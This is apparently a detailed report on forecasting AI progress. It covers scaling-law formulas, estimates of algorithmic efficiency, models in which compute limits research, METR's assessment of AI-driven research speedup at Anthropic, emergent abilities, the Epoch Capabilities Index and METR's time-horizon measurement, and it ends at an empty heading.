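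*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) proposes a replacement for the Chinchilla formula, which can't represent overfitting and treats repeated text as if it were new. The Chinchilla formula also gives an infinite loss as the amount of data shrinks to nothing, although a model that had learned nothing would be guessing, and its loss would be finite. Bryant's formula caps the loss at the level of guessing and reduces to the Chinchilla formula when fresh data is plentiful. When data is expensive, the best choice under Bryant's formula is a smaller collection of text and more epochs. Forecasters who use it also need to estimate how much unique text will be available, because compute alone no longer determines the loss.

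### Whether the exponent stays constant

The predictions for GPT-4 and Marin's model are good evidence that one exponent can hold over several orders of magnitude, at least for a fixed method. Some theory also supports this. Kaplan and colleagues had no such theory in 2020, and they admitted that this made it hard to know when to trust their laws.

Theorists disagree about what determines the exponents. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the data exponent from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as a model sees more of the preceding text, and how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with distance. The exponent calculated from these measurements alone was consistent with the losses of trained models. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) instead attributes the exponent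 mainly to the training process. It reports that language statistics predict a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, which agrees with the early part of training, but that loss later falls faster, with an exponent of about one third.

Both exponents in the revised Chinchilla formula are close to one third. If both were exactly one third, the compute exponent would be one sixth, or 0.167, which is between the original and revised values. The disagreement about where the exponent comes from matters for long forecasts. If it comes from the text, it could change when laboratories train on more code or generated data, whereas a new training algorithm could change it if it comes from the training process.

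There is also evidence against a constant exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in their best results, which they took to suggest that even smaller models might be best at large budgets. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) found that loss falls quickly early in a training run and then slows abruptly, so its logarithmic plot looks like two straight lines joined at a bend. Larger models reach the bend at a lower loss and improve faster after it. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* proposes a general formula for curves with such bends, but forecasters can't use it to detect a bend that occurs beyond the small runs they fit it to.

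A formula that closely fits existing training runs can also extrapolate poorly. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a new one on several sets of published training runs. On one set, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the runs used to fit it, but its error was more than six times as large on the most distant runs as on those inside the fitted range. On another set, the new formula halved the error inside the range but was hardly better far outside it (2.32, compared with 2.46 for the Chinchilla formula). The new formula did much better than the Chinchilla formula when the fit used a more limited selection of the same runs, so part of the problem may be which small models researchers choose to train.

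The exponent becomes very hard to measure at the largest scales. By the revised formula, going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.02. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss varied by roughly that much between runs that differed only in their random starting point. To tell a constant exponent from a slowly changing one, a laboratory would have to train several models at each scale, and each of the largest would cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

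## Better algorithms as a third multiplier

Developers keep improving their training methods, and forecasters call the combined gains algorithmic efficiency. The term covers anything that lowers the compute needed for a given result, including new network designs, better procedures for adjusting the weights, and a better balance between parameters and tokens. It usually covers better data too. Central estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency range from less than twofold to about twentyfold a year.

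### Estimates of the yearly gain

The most direct approach is to pick an old result and measure how much less compute a newer algorithm needs to match it. Hernandez and Brown did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, matching its accuracy took 44 times less compute, which is the source of their rate of 1.7-fold a year. This approach works only for results the old algorithm could also reach. For a task that no 2012 network could do, the old algorithm might have needed an enormous amount of compute, and nobody can measure the saving. Hernandez and Brown therefore thought that the 44-fold figure might greatly understate progress, and that efficiency often improves faster before anyone first achieves a capability than afterwards.

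For language models, Ho and colleagues (2024) used published results instead of retraining old models. They collected more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text datasets, WikiText and the Penn Treebank, and fitted a scaling law with a time term. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year, with an interval from 1.8 to 5.3. Compounded over ten years, the gain is about 33,000-fold, with a range from 380-fold to 17 million-fold.

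Newer models tend to be larger, so a fit can't easily separate the effect of compute from the effect of release date. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill of MIT that correcting for this could lower the total gain from 22,000-fold to about 2,200-fold. The yearly gain would then fall only from 2.8-fold to about 2.2-fold.

Ho and colleagues tried to avoid the problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which appeared in December 2025 and measures progress with a capability index instead of loss. They assumed that

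index score = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had trained several sizes with the same recipe, so differences in score came from compute and not from newer methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

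The result is very sensitive to k. A lower k means that compute explains less of the improvement and algorithms explain more, and the exponential magnifies the difference. The table shows the result from each family alone, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain among the most capable models | Yearly gain among models with the best algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
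| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold (2 to 10) | 8-fold (6 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1 to 10) | 4-fold (3 to 6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7 to 50) | 30-fold (20 to 40) |

The *Rosetta Stone* researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 figures but had no strong reason to leave them out. The sixfold figure is also not quite comparable with the earlier 2.8-fold figure, because an index score reflects post-training as well as pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models alone was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though those models cost much more to run.

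The sixfold estimate also depends on knowing how much compute developers used. The best index score rose by 0.55 a year. If algorithms supplied 0.30 of that, compute must have supplied the other 0.25, which requires compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year if k is 0.168. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still put the growth of training compute at fivefold a year in November 2026. But if compute grew only 1.7-fold a year, which is possible for recent models given Kaplan's disclosure, the same calculation gives about 15-fold a year for algorithms.

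Researchers also disagree about catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match what another model has already done. The last column of the table tracks this more closely, because a model can have excellent algorithms without being large enough to set records. Its central estimate is 9-fold a year, compared with 6-fold for record-setting models. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with very small models suggest slower progress. They account for less than a hundredfold gain between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. The size of the model that a developer is trying to match explains much of the disagreement.

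### Savings that grow with scale

To test whether better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, Ho and colleagues (2024) let the scaling exponents in their model improve over time. The estimated changes were tiny, and a version in which only the exponents improved predicted held-out results about as well as one with no algorithmic progress. They concluded that progress through better exponents was negligible.

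Gundlach and colleagues reached a different conclusion by training models themselves. In their experiments with a small transformer, most single changes made less than a twofold difference, and the combined saving over an LSTM was only 7.9-fold. Other studies suggest further savings of about 2-fold from mixture-of-experts designs, 3-fold from better data and 1.6-fold from better tokenizers, which would bring the total to 76-fold. That is still almost 300 times smaller than the 22,000-fold figure.

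To look for the missing gain, they trained both designs at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The gains from improvements to the transformer since 2017 did not grow with scale, which may be why a fit to historical data found so little change in the exponents.

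Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, gives the following breakdown.

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Saving at 2023 budgets | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | Yes |
| Chinchilla's split between parameters and tokens | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| All other changes studied | 2.6-fold | No |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 88% of the doublings do |

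This total corresponds to 2.1-fold a year. It closes most of the gap with the 22,000-fold estimate, leaving a factor of 6.5 that better data or many small inventions might explain. But the extrapolation goes very far beyond such small models, and it assumes the LSTMs were trained about as well as LSTMs can be. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might shrink the difference between the two.

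To see how this changes the simple product, suppose that in a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP, each FLOP with a new design does as much as ten with the old one, and that this multiple doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Training compute | True multiple | Effective compute | Effective compute if the multiple stayed at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10 | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 40 | 4 × 10²¹ | 10²¹ |
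| 10²² FLOP | 160 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 640 | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |

A forecaster who measures the multiple in the smallest run and applies it to the largest gets an answer 64 times too low. A worse mistake is to treat growth in measured algorithmic efficiency as independent of growth in compute. If compute grows tenfold a year, measured efficiency doubles every year, even though nobody has invented anything since the first year. The doubling would stop if compute stopped growing, but the forecaster would expect it to continue.

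Gundlach and colleagues show that something similar can happen with real designs. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises 63 percent a year, but their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at a constant factor of two. Someone planning for the next few years needs the gain relative to current methods, but long historical series measure it relative to methods that nobody uses any more.

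Developers with small budgets have also gained much less from better algorithms than those with large budgets. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware whose price-performance doubles every two years. An invention that helps mainly at large scale will look unimpressive in the small experiments laboratories use to screen ideas, so a laboratory short of compute might never notice it.

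*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 would multiply capability by ten under the simple product A × T, but it has no effect under this formula until T rises too. The same appendix suggests a more hopeful reading of Gundlach and colleagues' result. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep getting larger. If compute stalled, they could look for methods that help at existing scales, although the past record can't show how many such methods exist.

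### When algorithmic progress itself needs compute

The two multipliers may also be linked because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out what this would mean for time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. They started from the trend that the time horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and from the apparently steady growth rate of the compute OpenAI used for research and training.

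Their model assumes that time horizon depends only on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute C. Algorithmic efficiency improves according to a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

E is the compute spent on experiments. The numerator means that more experiments bring faster progress, and the denominator means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. If A grows too slowly, the numerator pulls ahead and progress speeds up. If A grows too fast, the denominator catches up and progress slows. Growth therefore settles at the rate where the two rise together:

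growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

At recent rates of compute growth, the adjustment has a half-life of months. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that experiments and training keep constant shares of the total, so C and E grow at the same rate, g. Effective compute then grows at (1 + λ/β) × g. Because time horizon and compute have both grown steadily, time horizon must be a power of effective compute, with some exponent γ. The result is

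growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Only g, the growth rate of compute, can change. If it halves, the growth rate of time horizon also halves, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

The simple product would predict a much milder slowdown than the linked model. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold, which is Whitfill and colleagues' own estimate, so effective compute grows 14-fold. If compute growth then drops to twofold, the simple product treats algorithmic growth as unaffected, and effective compute grows sevenfold. In the linked model, algorithmic growth also halves in logarithmic terms, to about 1.9-fold, and effective compute grows only 3.7-fold. Over ten years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 500.

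They tested the model by checking whether time horizon follows a power law in compute when the algorithms stay the same. They compared models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 family and in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, mostly estimating time horizons from benchmark scores. One shared slope explained 91 percent of the variation left after accounting for differences between families and benchmarks, or 95 percent after they corrected for models with an inefficient balance of parameters and data. The curve flattened slightly at the top, and they didn't consider evidence from two families decisive. The test also doesn't show how strongly algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, which is the assumption that makes the predicted effect of a slowdown so large.

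The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its own compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumes that growth continues at the final rate after 2030.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

The delay is longer at 80 percent reliability because models start further from that milestone, so they have more of the distance left to cover when compute growth slows.

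The trends behind the model may not be steady. Epoch AI reports that growth in time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Unless compute growth sped up by the same proportion, the ratio between the two growth rates wasn't constant even in the period that Whitfill and colleagues used.

A bigger question is whether compute is the only input to research. By assuming that it is, the model excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems find better algorithms, those algorithms make the systems better researchers, and progress accelerates without any new chips. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour, L, by replacing E in their equation with E^(1−α) × L^α. If labour grows as fast as compute, the result is unchanged. But suppose AI systems do the research and the amount they get done is proportional to A. With compute held fixed, the equation becomes

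growth rate of A ∝ A^(αλ − β)

If αλ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and a shortage of new compute need not delay the milestones. If αλ is smaller than β, progress gradually slows, even with AI systems doing the research. The projected delays of four and seven years therefore hold only if compute limits research and AI labour can't make up for the shortage.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

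METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It accepts no payment from AI companies for this work, although they give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Its researchers examined Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

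*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post by thezvi, includes much of METR's summary. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, histories of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures on training compute, staff numbers, internal surveys and records of its spending on running AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive.

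METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure the company's progress. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR put the speedup at around twofold but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. An earlier Anthropic estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae attributes the difference to METR's inclusion of newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

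The number depends a good deal on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and a drop to 1.4 when the comparison includes other laboratories' models. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on messier work. If progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, a return to the normal rate would also look like a speedup.

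METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but thought other causes had mattered a great deal in late 2025. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI assistance accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without it the pace would have been roughly 1.2 times the old one. Employees told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant and so far does little research entirely by itself. In informal Slack polls, some estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

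Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR disclosed that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. KSL reported that McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

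The 80 percent share has drawn two main objections. One, from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, is that Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by about the same amount, but not until late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second doubling, the industry's best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and nostalgebraist sees no sign of that. The lower figure of 1.4 for all laboratories fits this explanation fairly well, since part of Anthropic's speedup would then be catching up. thezvi argues that data on unreleased models make a one-off jump less likely, but a lasting benefit from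 reinforcement learning would also produce a steeper line.

The other objection concerns compute for experiments, as distinct from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute, because otherwise their extra ideas would have to wait to be tested. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, a 1.9-fold speedup takes 3.2 times as much research labour if compute is unchanged, but only 1.9 times as much of each if they rise together. In the second case, labour accounts for 55 percent of the speedup, and reducing METR's 80 percent in that proportion puts AI's share at 44 percent. Tadepalli's own estimate is also below 50 percent. Part of the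 disagreement is about whether to credit AI with the effect of the extra compute, since on Tadepalli's account AI made that compute worth buying.

Whichever explanation is right, the speedup makes a large difference to the third multiplier. Index scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, so a slope 1.9 times as steep means raising the annual growth factor to the power 1.9. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, with fourfold from training compute and 2.5-fold from algorithms, it would now be growing about 79-fold a year. If training compute still grew fourfold, algorithms would have to supply the remaining 20-fold.

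| Speedup in index scores | Implied growth of effective compute per year | Implied growth of algorithmic efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 1.4 (other laboratories included) | 25-fold | 6-fold |
| 1.5 (low end of METR's interval) | 32-fold | 8-fold |
| 1.9 (METR's central estimate) | 79-fold | 20-fold |
| 2.8 (high end of METR's interval) | 630-fold | 160-fold |

A forecaster who had measured a 2.5-fold rate before October 2025 and assumed it would continue would have been wrong by a factor of eight within a year, on METR's central estimate. Assuming a constant 20-fold rate instead would be no safer. If AI assistance is the main cause, the rate should rise as models improve, unless something else starts to limit research. METR saw no such limit for the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times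 during the assessment. If reinforcement learning is the main cause, the rate could fall back once developers have used up the easy gains. To the extent that progress comes from compute for experiments, it will slow when spending does.

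## From lower prediction error to better performance on tasks

Loss is an average over every token in a text, but only a few of those tokens may decide whether an answer is right. Suppose one token in a thousand contains the answer to a question. If a larger model raises the probability of the right token from 1 percent to 90 percent, the loss on that token falls by 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045. By the revised Chinchilla formula, going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP lowers the average loss by about 0.02, more than four times as much. A drop of that size could mean that the model answers several kinds of hard question correctly, or that it predicts punctuation slightly better.

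Models with lower loss usually score higher on benchmarks than others trained in the same way. But the relationship can be far from linear, especially for tasks that require getting many things right.

### Smooth progress on steps, sudden success on tasks

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the model completes the task with probability pⁿ. Suppose also that the error rate on each step halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

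| Training compute | Success on one step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 50% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 75% | 6% | practically 0 |
| 10²² FLOP | 87.5% | 26% | 0.1% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 93.8% | 52% | 4% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 96.9% | 73% | 20% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 98.4% | 85% | 46% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 99.2% | 92% | 68% |

A test with 100 problems would probably not detect any improvement on the 50-step task from the first hundredfold increase in compute. The next thousandfold increase raises the success rate from almost zero to nearly half, while the success rate on single steps improves by less in each successive row. Longer tasks need more compute before this rise occurs. To reach the same success rate on a task five times as long, step errors must be five times rarer, which here takes about 200 times the compute.

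Real models complete more long tasks than pⁿ would predict, because they can correct mistakes and because their mistakes tend to cluster in particular attempts.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. The paper collects dozens of examples. On a test of short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but scores rose steeply at about 13 billion parameters (2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute). If important abilities appear like this, forecasters can't predict them from a smooth loss curve.

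Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method creates most of these jumps. The arithmetic test gave credit only when every digit was right, which is the pⁿ of the example above. When they counted the wrong characters in each answer instead, GPT-3's results improved smoothly with size. (In the 50-step example, the average number of wrong steps falls from 25 to 12.5 to 6.3 and so on, with no jump.) With larger test sets, they also found that the small models' accuracy was low but above zero. More than 92 percent of the apparently emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact matching and multiple choice. They could also make image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly enough.

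Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this, noting that exact matching might hide gradual improvement and that loss on many tasks was already falling while accuracy stayed flat. They considered the explanation incomplete because jumps also occurred in classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. But choosing the most probable option also involves a threshold. A model that gives the right option a probability of 40 percent is correct if three wrong options have 20 percent each, and incorrect if one of them has 45 percent. Its accuracy can stay flat while the right option gains probability, then jump when that option becomes more probable than every wrong one.

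The 2023 reply gives convincing evidence that many reported jumps don't reflect an abrupt change inside the model. The jumps still matter, because someone who needs a correct sum or a working program has little use for one that is nearly right. Forecasters can try to predict them by finding a quantity that improves smoothly, extrapolating it, and converting the result into the score they care about. This works only for abilities they have already thought to test, and only if the conversion holds for models they haven't seen.

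### Predicting scores from smaller models

OpenAI used this method for GPT-4. It predicted the model's final loss, and it used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict the logarithm of GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems.

Few outsiders can afford to train such a series, so *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used about 100 public models instead. It found that a few underlying dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation in the models' scores on standard benchmarks, and that the first accounted for most of it. Within a family of models trained by the same recipe, these dimensions rose in line with the logarithm of compute, although families differed in how much compute they needed to reach a given level. The paper then used an S-shaped curve to predict performance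 on harder tasks from these dimensions. Fitted only to weaker models, the curve predicted several supposedly emergent abilities and how well GPT-4 would do on tasks that require a series of actions. This is good evidence that benchmark scores predict one another, but a forecaster who starts from compute still has to guess how efficiently a future family will use it.

Performance on a single benchmark is harder to forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined data on 46 tasks and found that only 39 percent closely followed a simple linear relation between loss and performance. On the other tasks, as loss fell, performance was noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse or jumped suddenly. Seemingly minor changes to the experiment could also change the trend completely. Averaging over many tasks hides much of this variation,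 which is one reason averages are easier to forecast.

None of those 46 tasks required a model to write out its own solution. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested prediction on tasks that do. They used Pythia, a public family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and saved copies from different points in training. Each copy attempted 128 school mathematics problems from a benchmark called GSM8K, many times over. They scored a model by its pass rate, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and fitted

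−log(pass rate) = E + K / C^α

where C is training compute and the other three numbers depend on k. Allowing more attempts made the curve steeper. The exponent α rose from about 0.12 to 0.38, and E, the part that compute can't remove, fell from about 2 to zero.

They then held out the result for the largest model, which took 2.2 × 10²² FLOP to train, and tried to predict it from models trained with less compute. For 1 or 100 attempts per problem, the forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the largest model's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models within about one and a half orders of magnitude. The remaining error for 1 or 100 attempts was about 10 percent of the logarithm of the pass rate, which would turn a true pass rate of 5 percent into a forecast of 3.7 or 6.7 percent. A fit that used parameters and tokens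 separately, instead of total compute, matched the smaller models more closely but predicted the largest one no better.

If training compute grows fourfold a year, it increases by two orders of magnitude in a little over three years and by about six over a ten-year forecast. The fitted constants may also fail to carry over to new training methods. An E of 2 would limit the pass rate to about 14 percent regardless of compute, but later models solve nearly all of GSM8K.

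A third formula, based on the probability that a model assigns to a correct written solution, was much more stable. Its constants barely changed when Schaeffer and colleagues fitted it to models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. So the link between prediction error on relevant text and success on a task can hold over a wide range of compute, at least within one family of models. But the formula's forecasts for the largest model were no more accurate overall than those of the other two. To use it years ahead, a forecaster would also have to predict the probability that a future model will assign to the correct solutions.

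### How the capability index puts benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale, using a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who took different exams. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Each further point of capability multiplies the odds of success by e^α, where α is the benchmark's slope. A benchmark with a steep slope therefore separates similar models well but is useful over a narrower range of capability. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

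| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The scale can compare models that have no test in common. Suppose model A scores 39 percent on WeirdML and model B scores 59 percent, which puts them at 140 and 150. If B also scores 72 percent on ARC-AGI and model C scores 88 percent, C is at about 155. That puts C about 15 points ahead of A, even if nobody has tested A on ARC-AGI or C on WeirdML.

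Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so a computer searches for the values of all three parameters that best fit all the scores. The original version, from Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone* paper, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI now estimates a range of plausible values for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near the extremes provide little information.

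The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 150 doesn't mean a model is 15 percent more capable than one at 130. Because the fit uses no release dates or compute figures, the index is suitable for estimating algorithmic efficiency, and the steady rise in the best models' scores isn't simply an assumption of the method.

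Reducing a model to one number loses information about its strengths. In the original data, Anthropic's models did better than expected from their overall capability on a software benchmark and worse on one that required interpreting images, while Google's tended to do the reverse. Adding several difficult coding benchmarks would therefore favour developers that had concentrated on code. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can optimize for well-known benchmarks, which would make their models look more capable than they are.

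### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon uses the same kind of curve, but it measures difficulty in human working time. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no such times, it uses estimates. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits the curve

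success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The horizon at 80 percent reliability is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a β of 0.6, for example, it is only a tenth as long, so a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 percent has one of about 70 minutes at 80 percent.

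A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much sooner. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of skilled people new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

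The tasks are also tidier than most work. A program can score them, they involve no other people, and few penalize a mistake heavily. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to this and to the small, unrepresentative group of people whose times METR used. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR acknowledges the lack of realism and has found that models do worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which models handle much shorter tasks than the benchmark trend would suggest, and he argues that the gap is growing. If horizons on ordinary work were instead shorter by a constant factor, the trend could still be useful, because the factor would only delay each milestone.

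### What happens when the tasks run out

METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50 percent point to locate it. In January 2026, it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes Joel Becker of METR as saying that adding or removing a single task might have changed the result to 8 or 20 hours.

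Because there are so few long tasks, the fitted curve's shape at one end affects the estimate at the other. In a review of its own method, METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50 percent horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, because better results on short tasks made the curve steeper and a steeper curve crosses 50 percent earlier. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours. *How to game the METR plot* describes an earlier case in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60 percent of the one- to two-hour tasks but received a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours.

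Other reasonable choices also make a difference:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6's or similar models' 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only private tasks | 12 hours becomes 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use a different reasonable curve | up to 35% lower |
| Correct for errors in human task times | perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |
| Treat all tasks above 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | 10 to 15% lower |

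Errors in human times matter most for the longest tasks. METR estimates that, in 80 percent of cases, a single person's time is within a factor of three of the task's true length and a researcher's estimate is within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest disproportionately have times that are too high, so the best models' horizons are probably somewhat overestimated.

By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but few experienced programmers have a free month to attempt one. METR also pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's revised evaluations in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable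 Tasks* (2026), the revision added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. When models had to design new evaluations of AI, METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A program can't easily score such work, so developers find it harder to improve models' performance on it through reinforcement learning.

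### A scale without equal intervals

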